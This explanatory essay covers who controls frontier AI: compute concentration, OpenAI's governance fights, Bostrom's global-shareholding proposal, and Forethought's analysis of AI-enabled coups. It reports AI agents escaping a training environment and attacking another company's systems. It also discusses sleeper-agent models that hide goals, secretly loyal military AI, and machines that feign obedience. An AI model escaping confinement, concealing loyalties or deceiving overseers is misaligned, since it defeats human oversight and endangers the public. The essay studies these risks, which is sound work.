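# Spreading control over advanced AI beyond a few developers: the advocates, their methods and their critics

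## What it means to spread control over advanced AI

A few companies build artificial intelligence (AI) models at or near the highest current capability. These frontier developers include OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Anthropic, which makes Claude; Google DeepMind, which makes Gemini; and Meta and SpaceX, which run their own AI laboratories. Many non-profit groups, some researchers and some companies want to spread control over these systems, which means giving more people or bodies a share in using, building, governing or owning them. Much of their concern is about power concentration, in which a small group uses AI to gain unchecked power over others. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) classes this as a systemic risk, meaning one that arises from the way AI enters the economy and politics and can occur without any single system misbehaving.

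The usual slogan is "democratising AI", but people who use it often don't say what they would share. *Understanding "Democratization" in NLP and ML Research* (2024) examined papers on language processing and machine learning that had democratisation as an explicit theme. Of these papers, 75% stated no goal for it and 59% did not explain how it would happen. The stated goals were mostly wider access and use, particularly for people without expertise. Wider access is worthwhile, but using a model is only one of several ways to have control over it.

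### From training to the user's screen

An AI model of this kind is a very large mathematical function. It takes in text as numbers, multiplies and adds them through many layers, and outputs a prediction of the next piece of text. The prediction depends on the model's weights, which are numbers that start out random. During training, a program compares each prediction with the text that actually followed and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. After trillions of these comparisons, the model has absorbed a great deal of knowledge but does not yet behave like an assistant. In a further stage, called post-training, the developer trains it on examples of good answers, rewards it for solving problems, and decides what it should refuse to do.

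Advanced AI runs on specialised chips in data centres, and the company that trains a model does not always own the computing power (compute) it uses. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), a set of estimates from a research group that tracks the industry, OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use and instead rent from Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Oracle and CoreWeave. SpaceX rents some of its capacity to Anthropic and Google, with which it competes, so a frontier developer may depend on a rival for compute.

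A model's finished weights are stored in files. A trillion weights at one byte each take up one terabyte, which fits on an ordinary disk, so weights that cost a fortune to produce cost almost nothing to copy. This makes the choice between keeping the weights and publishing them unusually important. If the developer keeps them, the model is closed, and people can use it only through the developer's service. The company runs the model on its own servers, which receive users' requests and return answers. Running a trained model is called inference, and whoever does it can monitor or limit requests, alter the model or withdraw access. If the developer publishes the weights, the model is open-weight, and anyone may download, run and alter it. The developer cannot recall the copies or shut them all down centrally.

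Developers who release open weights still keep a good deal of control. *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) reserves "open source" for releases that also include the training data and code, so that others can replicate or study the work. OLMo, from the research institute Ai2, is one such release. Mozilla, which campaigns for open AI, examined sixteen notable releases for *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) and found that none supplied the information about training data that the Open Source Initiative's definition requires. Licences can also add conditions, though courts have tested little of this. By Lambert's account, the licence of the Chinese model Kimi K3 requires a separate agreement from inference services above a threshold of $20 million, and that of another Chinese model, GLM-5.3, requires a security review above $10 billion.

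### Use, building, governing and ownership

*Democratising AI* (Seger et al., 2023) distinguishes four meanings of the phrase: democratising the use of AI, its development, its profits and its governance. It also finds that these aims sometimes conflict. The same categories can be applied to control over AI, though it makes sense to treat profits and ownership together, because profits usually follow ownership and ownership can bring votes as well as money.

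*Use* means being able to put a model to work on one's own tasks. Free accounts, low prices and simple interfaces spread it.

*Building* means being able to make or change a model. Published weights, code and data help with this. So does public AI, meaning models, data and compute that public or non-profit bodies provide for general use.

*Governing* means having a say in the rules on what a model may do, who may have it, and whether the developer should train the next one. Laws, boards, regulators and citizens' assemblies are all ways to distribute that say.

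*Ownership* means holding the company, the chips or the weights as property, with a claim on what they earn.

Any one of these can easily exist without the rest. Epoch AI puts the number of people who use OpenAI's products at around one billion. A model could have that many users while a board of five people decided what it refuses, what it costs and when it is withdrawn. Giving another billion people accounts would spread its use further without adding anyone to the board.

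People can also own part of an AI company without having much say in how it is run. Anthropic filed in October 2026 to sell shares to the public. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, interprets the filing to mean that the founders will still largely run the company indefinitely through a special class of share, and that together with the employees they can overrule the trust set up as part of the company's governance. Someone who buys ordinary stock gets a claim on the profits but very little influence over the model.

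A definition of control helps in judging how much each kind of share is worth. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines it as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them, and stresses that it is always relative to who has it and at what level. A nurse who gets a chatbot to draft a letter is in control at the level of the letter, but has no control over whether the chatbot will still be there next month. The paper also lists conditions for being in control, including a working loop of sensing, deciding and intervening. This is a demanding test for shared governance. A citizens' panel that votes on a rule must also be able to find out whether the developer followed it (sensing) and to act if the developer did not (intervening).

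The four aims can also conflict. Publishing a model's weights gives many people the means to build, but it also prevents any governing body, however democratic, from later withdrawing the weights. A public with a real say over AI might well choose to keep some models closed.

The word "concentration" causes similar confusion. Developing models, running them as a service and directing their daily work are separate activities, and each can be in few hands or many. At present a few companies do the most advanced development, large providers are coming to dominate the services, and an enormous number of users decide which tasks the models perform. One person can therefore call AI highly concentrated and another call it widely dispersed, and both may be right. Users direct a model only for as long as the provider lets them, but the same is true of anyone who rents a server or keeps money in a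 bank, and contracts, law and the provider's need for customers ordinarily make such arrangements dependable. A provider would have less reason to keep its customers happy, however, if it could gain more by using its models itself than by renting them out.

### How concentrated development is

Compute is the clearest indicator of who can build the most advanced AI. Epoch AI estimated how much compute the leading developers were using at the end of 2025, measured in equivalents of the Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip.

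| Developer | Median estimate (H100 equivalents) | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 |

The intervals are wide enough that the top two could be in the reverse order. Ownership of the chips is more concentrated, and the concentration is growing. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the compute that Epoch AI could track at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Epoch AI could not track all of the world's chips, so the true share may differ. But Epoch AI found that most AI compute probably does not yet go to frontier developers.

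Sales are also concentrated in a few companies. OpenAI and Anthropic's combined annualized revenue rose from $30 billion at the start of 2026 to $105 billion by August, according to *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026). OpenAI accounted for more than $40 billion of that, and Anthropic for a reported $65 billion. *Enterprise coding spending reached $34 billion this year* (Rojas, 2026) reported that two companies receive 70% of what businesses spend on AI coding tools, and that one of them has a majority of the market. Shares may differ for other uses of AI.

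The cost of a frontier model depends on what one includes. The narrowest measure is the cost of the final training run. A chart in Poleg's *The price of the frontier*, based on Epoch AI's data up to July 2026, shows that the most expensive run to date cost hundreds of millions of dollars, roughly ten times as much as GPT-4's in 2023. Over a little more than three years, the cost therefore about doubled each year. Epoch AI calculated in 2024 that it had grown somewhat faster, by 2.4 times a year since 2016, though both figures are uncertain.

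Companies spend far more on working out what to train than on the final training runs. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development in 2024, of which only some $500 million went to the final runs of models it released. The rest paid for experiments, synthetic training data and basic research. Anthropic reportedly spent $4.1 billion on training in 2025, a figure that Epoch AI takes to cover all research and development. Anthropic's total bill for compute and infrastructure, including serving customers, was nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work* (2026). *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) bases that total on the company's share-sale filing, which Mowshowitz read as showing commitments of roughly $800 billion. Few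 public bodies could match either sum.

Despite sums like these, the best open-weight models are months, not years, behind the leading closed ones. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured each leading open-weight model's lag as the time since a publicly available closed model first reached its score on a capability index. On December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was 93 days behind. The best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. The date of measurement matters because this lag grows by a day every day until the next open release. Kimi's lag had been 64 days when its weights came out a month earlier.

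Other measures give somewhat longer gaps. Epoch AI found an average lag of four months since January 2026 on its own index. Barry reported a lag of six to seven months in cybersecurity in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. All of these comparisons use models the public can use, and Raschka notes that developers may have reached the same scores earlier with models they kept private. The gap to the real frontier is therefore probably longer than three months, though outsiders cannot measure by how much.

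### Why scaling favours a few developers

Models improve in a fairly regular way as developers add compute and data. Researchers call the pattern a scaling law. In its simplest form, the part of a model's prediction error that training can remove falls as a power of the compute, *C*:

removable error = *a* × *C*^(−*b*)

Here *a* and *b* are constants that researchers fit to experiments, and *b* is small. If *b* is 0.1, for example, a developer needs about nine times the compute to cut the removable error by a fifth, and more than eighty times the original amount to cut it by a fifth again. Better methods and cheaper chips reduce the expense, but the leading developers have them too. Each further cut of a fifth multiplies the budget needed, so fewer organisations can pay for it.

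The blog post *All Watched Over* (2026), whose author works on AI safety, compares this with the history of the computer. In the 1960s computers were large machines made by companies such as IBM. Hobbyists of the 1970s hoped that small, cheap machines would make computing available to everyone, and the personal computer largely did so. AI has so far moved in the opposite direction, into ever larger data centres, and the post warns that the few parties able to afford such systems may capture all the economic value they create. It also argues that people, institutions and legislators can still choose how to distribute access and power, so the technology does not determine the outcome.

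Costs reinforce the effect, because a developer pays for research once, however many customers it has. Research that costs $5 billion works out to $5 per user for a company with a billion users, but $5,000 per user for a company with a million. The company with more users can charge less or spend more on its next model. It can also use the same chips to serve customers and run experiments. OpenAI split its compute about evenly between the two in 2025, according to figures reported by Epoch AI. Automated research could add to the advantage. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's filing as a plan to have AI improve AI, and a claim that the business will lose to its rivals if it doesn't.

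Following is cheaper than leading, which works against all this. Epoch AI points out that if most of the money goes on exploration, a competitor who learns what worked can replicate the result for a fraction of the original cost. A follower can also use distillation, training one model on the outputs of another. Both help explain how a developer can be only months behind a leader that spends far more. But with either method, the leader still decides what gets built first.

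### Three objections

Critics make three main objections to spreading control. First, they say it would be unsafe because it brings proliferation, the spread of dangerous capabilities to more people and organizations. Some of these may deliberately use AI to cause harm, which Grey and Segerie call misuse. Second, they say it would be impractical because hardly anyone outside the largest companies can pay for the compute, staff and experiments that a frontier model requires. Third, they say it would be ineffective because people can receive an account, a download, a share certificate or a vote while those who already made the important decisions continue to make them.

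## OpenAI's founding promise and the fight over its ownership

OpenAI began in December 2015 as a small non-profit laboratory. Its founders wanted to stop any single company, and Google in particular, from owning the most advanced AI. Google already owned DeepMind. OpenAI has since become one of the largest frontier developers. For several years its founders, its critics and two state governments have argued over who should own it and who should be able to overrule its managers.

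### The founding promise

In May 2015 Sam Altman, then head of the start-up investor Y Combinator, wrote to Elon Musk that humanity almost certainly could not be stopped from developing AI, so it would be good if someone other than Google did it first. The message appears in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, a collection of founders' emails made public through a lawsuit and OpenAI's blog posts. Altman proposed that the technology belong to the world through a non-profit. A month later he wrote that the technology should serve individual empowerment, which he called "the distributed version of the future that seems the safest".

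Even the earliest plan, which would have spread the use of AI widely, left its governance to five rich men. The June email proposed Altman, Musk, Bill Gates, and the technology billionaires Pierre Omidyar and Dustin Moskovitz, who would decide how to use the AI for the good of the world when that wasn't obvious.

The public announcement came on 11 December. OpenAI (2015) wrote that AI should be an extension of individual human wills and "as broadly and evenly distributed as possible". The laboratory would encourage its researchers to publish and share any patents with the world. Donors had pledged $1 billion. Conn (2015) posted a copy of the statement the same day in *OpenAI Announced*, and in that copy the sentence about distribution ends with "as is possible safely". The word "safely" is missing from the version now on OpenAI's site, but it was already missing when a critic quoted the sentence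 within a week of the announcement, so both wordings may date from the start.

Musk and Altman explained their reasoning to the journalist Steven Levy in an interview quoted in Slate Star Codex's *Should AI Be Open?* (2015). Musk favored having many AIs over a few, saying, "We think probably many is good." Levy asked whether this would also empower a villain. Altman replied that most people are good, and that many AIs in many hands would stop the occasional bad actor. If there were only one AI and it was vastly more powerful than anything else, he said, nothing could counteract it once it went wrong or fell into the wrong hands.

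### Alexander's objection

The blogger Scott Alexander quoted this interview in an essay he published six days after the announcement. Altman and Musk worried about who would use a superhuman AI, but Alexander thought it more likely that nobody would be able to control one.

The argument concerns a race between two developers. Dr Good understands that a badly designed AI could escape control and will test a system for years before switching it on. Dr Amoral ignores that risk and just wants to finish first. Since testing takes time, Dr Good can win only by knowing more. If Dr Good publishes everything, Dr Amoral can download the plans and build the system at once, so openness would let "the most careless person in the world" set the pace.

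Alexander's conclusion depended on two conditions. One is a hard takeoff, a jump from modest to superhuman ability in perhaps weeks, which would leave no period when many people had useful AIs that could check one another. The other is that powerful AIs are hard to control and may resist correction. If progress is slow and control is easy, he granted, openness helps by stopping a sole owner from gaining too much power. But he thought society could recover from a monopoly, unlike extinction. Competitors had caught up with Microsoft, and governments break up companies that grow too strong.

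The first condition has not held so far. Capability has risen over years, and several developers have stayed within months of one another, which is closer to the world in which Alexander thought openness made sense. That could change if AI comes to do most AI research. The essay also assumed that ideas were the main obstacle, and that once researchers had a few basic principles, a careless rival would need little more than a supercomputer. But supercomputers turned out to be the expensive part, so today's Dr Amoral would need billions of dollars as well as the plans, unless Dr Good had also published the trained model's weights.

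Others defended openness at the time. Hibbard (2016), in *A Defense of Humans for Transparency in Artificial Intelligence*, hoped to turn public opinion against secret, large-scale AI projects. Krakovna (2016), in *Clopen AI*, asked which aspects of AI research should be open and which closed. This question is more useful than whether AI as a whole should be open, because a developer can publish its safety methods and keep its most capable model private.

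### Less open as capability grows

OpenAI's leaders read Alexander's essay. On 2 January 2016 Musk forwarded an email that recommended it, and within an hour Ilya Sutskever, the research director, replied to the other founders, accepting much of the argument. He wrote that as they got closer to building AI, "it will make sense to start being less open". He said the "open" in the name meant that everyone should benefit from AI once it existed, and that it was "totally OK to not share the science". Musk replied "Yup" to the email, which also said that sharing everything was still the right strategy in the short term because it helped with recruitment.

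This was three weeks after an announcement in which openness was a main attraction. The founders did not hide the qualification entirely. In March 2016 Greg Brockman, the chief technology officer, drafted an answer for a magazine's fact-checker in which he admitted that giving away research might not always be the best approach. A draft of the OpenAI Charter from April 2018 predicted more plainly that safety and security concerns would reduce publishing. It also committed the organisation to avoid uses of AI that "unduly concentrate power".

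Sutskever's position is coherent. A laboratory can keep its methods secret and still share what they produce, just as a drug company can keep a process secret and sell the medicine cheaply. But a promise that began with openness had become a promise about benefits. Sharing the science would have let outsiders build with it. Under the new promise, they could use only what the laboratory chose to offer, on terms it could change, and they would have to trust it to decide what counted as a benefit.

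Andrej Karpathy, a founding member who had moved to Musk's car company Tesla, raised a different problem in January 2018. He wrote to Musk that any published advance could be copied almost at once and achieved little without large-scale compute. If OpenAI could not match Google's scale and kept publishing, it might be helping Google "for free". On this view, openness strengthens whoever has the most computing power, which in 2018 was Google, the company OpenAI was meant to counterbalance.

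### The capped-profit company

In February 2016 Sutskever still thought that large computing clusters mattered less than ideas. But according to OpenAI (2024), the founders realised in early 2017 that building artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work, would cost billions of dollars a year. Despite the $1 billion in pledges, the non-profit had raised less than $45 million from Musk and a little over $90 million from everyone else.

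The founders agreed that they needed a company that could take investment, but not on who would run it. Musk wanted a majority of the equity, initial control of the board and the chief executive's job, and said that his control would shrink quickly as the board grew. Sutskever and Brockman did not believe it would. They wrote to him in September 2017 that the goal was "to avoid an AGI dictatorship", so it made no sense to build a structure in which he could become a dictator if he chose. They also admitted that the prospect of their own equity had kept them from raising the matter earlier. Musk left in February 2018. That December he told them, "This needs billions per year immediately or forget it", and said that even several hundred million dollars would be too little.

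In March 2019 OpenAI created a subsidiary to raise the money. Investors and employees could profit from their stakes up to a limit, which for the first round was 100 times the investment. Someone who put in $10 million could receive at most $1 billion, and anything above that would go to the non-profit. According to the draft announcement in the email archive, the non-profit's board would stay in charge. Only a minority of directors could hold a financial stake, and those who did could not vote where investors' interests might conflict with the mission.

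The cap was generous, since hardly any investment returns a hundredfold. It would have mattered in the case the founders had in mind, where AGI produced more wealth than any company ever had and most of it would otherwise have gone to shareholders.

### What the coalitions asked for

By 2024 OpenAI wanted a more ordinary structure that would attract more capital. Its first plan would have removed the non-profit's oversight of the business. OpenAI changed the plan after pressure from the attorneys general of Delaware and California, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025).

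Coalitions had been pressing the attorneys general of Delaware, where OpenAI was incorporated as a charity, and California, where it had its headquarters. EyesOnOpenAI brings together more than 50 non-profit, labour and philanthropic organisations, and Not For Private Gain includes former OpenAI employees. They argued that a charity must keep using its assets for its founding purpose, and that its directors may not simply pass them to private investors. OpenAI's beneficiaries were all of humanity, who could not practically sue together, so the law leaves enforcement to the state attorney general.

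The campaigners treated the nonprofit's control of OpenAI as the asset the attorneys general had to protect, so a fair price for it would not have been enough. The nonprofit's charitable purpose was to ensure that AGI benefited everyone, and controlling the company was its main means of doing so. If it sold that control, it could spend the proceeds on hospitals but could no longer stop a dangerous model.

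OpenAI (2025) answered one petition in a letter to Rob Bonta, the attorney general of California, maintaining that it had complied with the law and that many of the petition's arguments would "collapse under a fair account of the facts". The two sides also disagreed over which state's law applied. Normally a corporation's internal affairs follow the law of the state where it is incorporated, in this case Delaware. The petitioners argued that this rule did not apply and that Bonta could act under California law. Both states negotiated terms, so no court had to settle the question.

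### What the foundation got

The attorneys general let the restructuring go ahead in October 2025. Bonta told Fortune (2025) that he would not oppose it in court, and said his office had won concessions to protect charitable assets and safety. The business became a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside returns to shareholders. The non-profit, now the OpenAI Foundation, kept three kinds of power over the business.

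OpenAI's foundation owns 26% of the company's equity. Bracy (2026), in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status*, explains that the foundation also holds a special Class N share, which gives it almost complete control over who sits on the company's board. This share is separate from the equity, so the foundation could sell its whole financial stake and still choose the directors. Not For Private Gain points out that the foundation's right to dismiss directors is not exclusive.

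The third power concerns safety. The foundation's Safety and Security Committee can review OpenAI's technology and stop the release of a new product, as The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported from the Delaware statement. The California Department of Justice's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) bars the committee's chair from the company's board. The foundation may also inspect the company's models and research. It must give the attorneys general 21 days' notice before it accepts any limit on its rights.

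Compared with the first plan, the campaigners won a great deal. On paper, the foundation meets the conditions for control that Chin and colleagues set out: it can find out what the company is doing, decide whether that serves the mission, and intervene if it doesn't. But these powers matter little if nobody is inclined to use them. The critic Robert Weissman called the foundation's control "illusory" because he saw no evidence that the non-profit had ever imposed its values on the business. The best-known attempt to do so came in November 2023, when the non-profit's board dismissed Altman as chief executive. Most of the staff threatened to leave, and he was back within days.

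A year after the deal, campaigners who had written to Bonta published *OpenAI Report Card*, which examines how the foundation has used its position. The foundation's board has 11 members, nine of whom also sit on the company's board. The deal's terms required at least two who did not. OpenAI met that requirement in September 2026, about six weeks before the deadline, by appointing the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano. Parent organisations commonly share directors with their subsidiaries, which keeps the parent informed, but at OpenAI it means that nine people must oversee decisions they made themselves as directors of the company.

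Altman, Brockman and the director Adam D'Angelo also held equity in the chip company Cerebras when OpenAI signed a $20 billion contract with it, about two months after the deal with California. Altman's stakes in companies that do business with OpenAI are worth more than $2 billion. The founders' 2019 rule barred directors with a financial stake in OpenAI from voting on conflicts with the mission, but it didn't cover stakes in other companies.

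The safety powers had an early test in 2026, when a group of OpenAI's AI agents escaped from a training environment and attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Bonta's office is investigating. A committee's power to stop a release doesn't protect against accidents during training unless its members also monitor training, and Not For Private Gain had already questioned in November 2025 whether a handful of part-time directors could do that. The mission the directors serve has also become vaguer. In *The evolution of OpenAI's mission statement*, Willison (2026) found that the 2024 version had shrunk to a single sentence about benefiting all of humanity, with no mention of safety.

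### Musk's lawsuit and the planned share sale

Musk sued over the founding promise. He had given OpenAI $38 million in its first years, and he accused Altman and Brockman of turning a charity into a money-making business without telling him. The defence argued that Musk's donations came with no conditions and that OpenAI had to restructure to compete with Google DeepMind.

On 18 May 2026 a nine-person jury took less than two hours to find unanimously that Musk had sued too late. The jury was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted its finding, as OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reported. She said so much evidence supported the finding that she had been ready to dismiss the claims on the spot, according to Fortune (2026).

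The verdict left open whether OpenAI's leaders broke a charitable promise, and no court has yet ruled on it. The Decoder (2026), citing the verdict form, reported that jurors answered only questions about the time limit and did not reach the allegations themselves. They also did not decide whether Microsoft had helped with the alleged breach, according to Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring*. Musk announced an appeal. For now, enforcement rests with the two attorneys general, who reserved the right to go to court if OpenAI breaks the terms.

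OpenAI filed confidentially in June 2026 to sell shares to the public. Within days, 42 state attorneys general were investigating the company over user safety, data practices and child protection (Stan, 2026, *42 state AGs probe OpenAI days after IPO filing*). EyesOnOpenAI then asked the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US regulator of financial markets, to pause the sale or attach conditions until OpenAI fully explained its governance.

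The argument is sound, though it is odd for a coalition that wants to protect a charity to appeal to the interests of investors. The law obliges the foundation to put its mission above the share price. If it does so, for instance by holding back a profitable model, shareholders will lose money, and Bracy argues that they should know this before they buy. Disclosure would also help the foundation, since investors who had accepted the risk in writing would have less cause to complain when it put the mission first.

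### Bostrom's case for selling shares to the world

The philosopher Nick Bostrom thinks selling shares could spread control over AGI. In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025), he proposes that one or more companies develop AGI and that people and governments everywhere be able to buy shares in them.

In the fullest version, a single American company lists its shares on a stock exchange. Individuals, pension funds and foreign governments buy them, including governments the United States regards as rivals, perhaps with a limit of 20% for any one country. Charities that exist to benefit humanity also hold a block. The American government sets safety rules and can forbid a product or halt development, but it promises not to nationalise the company, tax it punitively or force foreigners to sell. To make the promise credible, the company places some of its data centres abroad.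 Bostrom suggests that a group of countries could also hold cryptographic keys to the data centres, which would stop running if too many of them withheld approval. In another version, several such companies compete, which is much closer to the present situation.

The proposal relies on property law because it already exists and courts have long used it to protect shareholders. Countries would need years to negotiate a new international body, and it might fail under pressure. Wide ownership would also give powerful people a reason to defend the arrangement. A rival government that expects to share in the profits has somewhat less reason to race or to sabotage the leader.

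That incentive could also work against safety, because an official whose savings are in an AI company has a reason to oppose a rule that delays its next model, as well as the company's seizure. Bostrom wants governments to stay free to regulate while investors feel safe from them, but a country whose elite owns the industry might not manage both.

The more familiar objection is that the rich would own most of the shares. The richest 1% of people own almost half of the world's wealth, and someone in a poor country could buy next to nothing. Bostrom accepts that this is unfair but argues that an American national project would be more unequal. He compares the two using the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that runs from 0, where everyone has the same, to 1, where one person has everything. He puts world share ownership at roughly 0.90 to 0.92. If Americans, who are 4.2% of the world's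 people, all held equal stakes in a national project, which is an optimistic assumption, and everyone else held nothing, the coefficient would be 1 − 0.042, or about 0.96. Governments, charities and religious bodies could also buy shares for people too poor to invest, and taxes on the profits would benefit many more.

This is a fair reply to anyone who wants to nationalise AI in the name of equality. It is a weaker reply to anyone who proposes a project run by all countries together, which would be more equal than either. Bostrom answers that those who now hold power would be unlikely to agree to such a project, and that it might be too slow to compete.

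The calculation also assumes that money and influence go together. Bostrom's example has three classes of share, with 1, 10 and 1,000 votes per share. If a company issued a million one-vote shares and a thousand 1,000-vote shares, the holders of about 0.1% of the shares would have half the votes. He writes that both profits and votes should ideally be widely held, but the model allows founders to keep a large degree of control.

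### Anthropic's share sale as a test

Anthropic's sale of shares in November 2026 came close to the financial half of this model by letting the public buy into a leading developer that had been open mainly to selected investors. The sale did little to spread voting power because the founders kept their special class of shares.

Anthropic's other safeguard is its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a panel of people with no financial stake in the company. Anthropic created it in 2023 and gave it the right to elect some of the directors, with the number meant to grow to a majority. The trust keeps a role in governing the company after the sale. It can object, and the directors it elects may be more willing to ask awkward questions. But insiders can overrule the trust, as Mowshowitz noted, so it cannot stop them if they are determined.

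OpenAI's Class N share gives the equivalent power to a charity, which has a legal duty to the public and two attorneys general watching it. Anthropic's founders answer to far fewer people. Their defenders can argue that outside shareholders would probably press for faster growth, and that founders who care about safety need protection from that pressure. These founders may well care about safety, but the arrangement depends on their continuing to do so. Sutskever and Brockman made the same objection to Musk in 2017.

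Wider voting rights might not help much in a crisis either. Bostrom expects that if AI advances very quickly, rules and formal procedures will fall behind, and the outcome will depend increasingly on the values and competence of whoever holds the key positions. Shareholders voting at an annual meeting could choose some of those people in advance but could do little about a decision that had to be made within a week.

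## The argument that a small group could seize power with AI

In 2017 Sutskever and Brockman told Musk that OpenAI's goal was to avoid an AGI dictatorship, but they did not explain how one might come about. The most detailed explanation since then is *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), written by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar for Forethought, an institute that researches AI strategy. A coup is an illegal seizure of state power by a small group. In an AI-enabled coup, AI systems do the work that the plotters would otherwise need human supporters to do.

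Forethought's April 2025 report concerns AI that outperforms the best human experts at designing weapons, planning strategy, persuading people and hacking, and that can control robots capable of replacing soldiers. Forethought considered such systems far beyond anything then available, but noted that many researchers and industry leaders thought they might arrive within five or ten years. If each copy ran as efficiently as a human brain, a company could probably afford to run millions or even billions of copies day and night by 2030.

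### The argument in five steps

1. Rulers have always needed many people to cooperate with them. Soldiers fight, officials carry out orders, and workers produce the wealth that pays for both. Any of them can refuse.
2. Advanced AI could do these people's work, so a ruler could manage without their consent.
3. A leader could have AI systems built to obey him alone. He might do this openly, which the report calls singular loyalty, or he might hide it, which it calls secret loyalty.
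4. A few people could have exclusive access to the most capable AI, and so plan, hack and design weapons far better than anyone who tried to stop them.
5. Courts, legislatures, strikes and protests work because people can withhold their cooperation and because no faction is vastly more capable than all the others. Without those conditions, the checks would fail.

If all this is right, a small group or even one person could take over a country, including an established democracy. The new ruler could then replace his allies with AI too, and might be very hard to remove.

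Loyal AI and exclusive access are separate advantages. Filan (2025), in *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, asked Davidson whether a coup would need both. Davidson thought that a head of state with an army of loyal machines could stage a coup without special AI advice, because the strategy would be obvious. He was less sure that exclusive access would be enough by itself, and thought its most likely use would be to get loyal machines into the army.

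### A route that begins within the law

Forethought describes four ways to seize power with military AI. A leader could command it openly, a developer could build a hidden loyalty into it, an attacker could hack it, or someone with much better AI than everyone else could secretly manufacture a new military force. Open command is the easiest to imagine, because every early step could be lawful.

The scenario starts with two countries close to war. Each expects the other to replace its soldiers with autonomous machines, so one country's army rushes to buy its own. Its president argues that he is the commander-in-chief, so the machines should obey him as soldiers and weapons always have. The developer trains them to obey both the law and the president, but nobody decides which comes first when the two conflict.

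Davidson did not expect the president to declare himself ruler at that point. He told Filan that a president in this position gains by looking legitimate and so would use no more force than he needed. The president might ignore one limit on his power and then another. When people protested, he could order the machines to clear the streets, an order human soldiers might have refused. He would replace officials who objected with AI systems. Eventually everyone would understand that nobody could stop him, though it might be hard to say exactly when the coup took place.

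### How few people a coup needs

Forethought counts more than 200 successful coups between 1950 and 2010, and a few battalions have sometimes been enough to seize power. This seems to contradict the claim that rulers need many people.

Davidson's answer to Filan draws on *Seizing Power*, a book by Naunihal Singh. Soldiers rarely want to fight one another, so most wait to see who will win and then join that side. The plotters' main task is to convince the whole army that they have already won. They may capture a radio station and announce that the senior generals support them, or call the generals to a meeting, tell them that everyone present has agreed to the coup, and wait to see whether anyone objects. A tenth of the army can succeed if each of the other soldiers believes that the rest have joined the coup.

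A small group can start a coup only if many people go along with it, and those people have to keep going along afterwards. Davidson mentioned a military government in Ghana that became so unpopular that it handed power back. Coups are very rare in mature democracies, where soldiers expect one another to refuse from the start.

AI could remove this dependence without replacing the whole army. Davidson thought it might be enough for 10% of military systems to be secretly loyal to the plotters, if the other 90% did nothing during a constitutional crisis. This is awkward for designers because doing nothing when the law is unclear sounds like the cautious choice. But few people would be comfortable with the alternative, a machine that decides for itself who the lawful government is.

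### Automation may be slow

Replacing an army, a civil service and a workforce with AI could take decades. *Extreme power concentration*, Hadshar's profile for the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, cites a 2023 survey in which AI researchers gave a 50% chance that AI would be able to do every human task by 2047, and a 50% chance that every occupation would be automated by 2116. AI has advanced a great deal since the survey, but the gap between the two dates still makes sense, because employers may take a long time to hand over jobs that a machine could already do.

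Drago and Laine (2025), in *The Intelligence Curse*, expect AI to replace office workers from the bottom up, starting when firms stop hiring juniors. They list regulation, unions, cost and sceptical managers among the things that could slow this down, and they expect robots to arrive later than office software. Davidson admitted to Filan that it was a simplification to picture robots replacing soldiers one for one. A real force would have hundreds of kinds of equipment running on hundreds of different AI systems.

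Forethought replies that partial automation could be enough, and that militaries will hurry to automate if they fear falling behind. Some of the danger also arises before the robots are in use. Governments have many legal powers that they seldom use because they lack the staff. With cheap AI labour, a leader could watch far more people and prosecute his opponents for offences that officials normally overlook.

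Slow automation would make a coup less likely. Human soldiers would keep their posts longer, and legislators would have more time to decide whom the machines should obey. The argument is most worrying if a war or a sudden advance in AI takes that time away.

### Whether the machines would stay loyal

A president who wants openly loyal machines needs AI that reliably does what he tells it. Much safety research aims at something close to this, as Filan pointed out, so making AI obedient wouldn't prevent this kind of coup and might help it. Davidson said that even if the machines only appeared to be obedient, the president could still take power with them and lose it to them later.

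Davidson thought the US Constitution was clearly meant to limit the president's control over the army, but it was not written with robots in mind. Reading it line by line, he could not be confident that it would rule out a robot army loyal to one man.

Secret loyalty is harder to achieve. In Forethought's account, the head of an AI company replaces his engineers with obedient AI systems and orders them to make the next generation secretly loyal to him. That generation does the same to its successors, until some of the descendants are running military equipment. Researchers have already trained models, known as sleeper agents, that hide a goal until they can act on it. But their deception is basic and easy to discover, and producing it takes a lot of technical work.

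Davidson gave Filan several reasons why a company might not dare to try. Someone could invent a better test five years later, run it on stored weights and expose the plot. Employees might look through the training records. Armies already worry about foreign spies and would inspect what they bought. The company would also have to make sure its hidden loyalty survived in those hundreds of specialised systems, which might be impossible.

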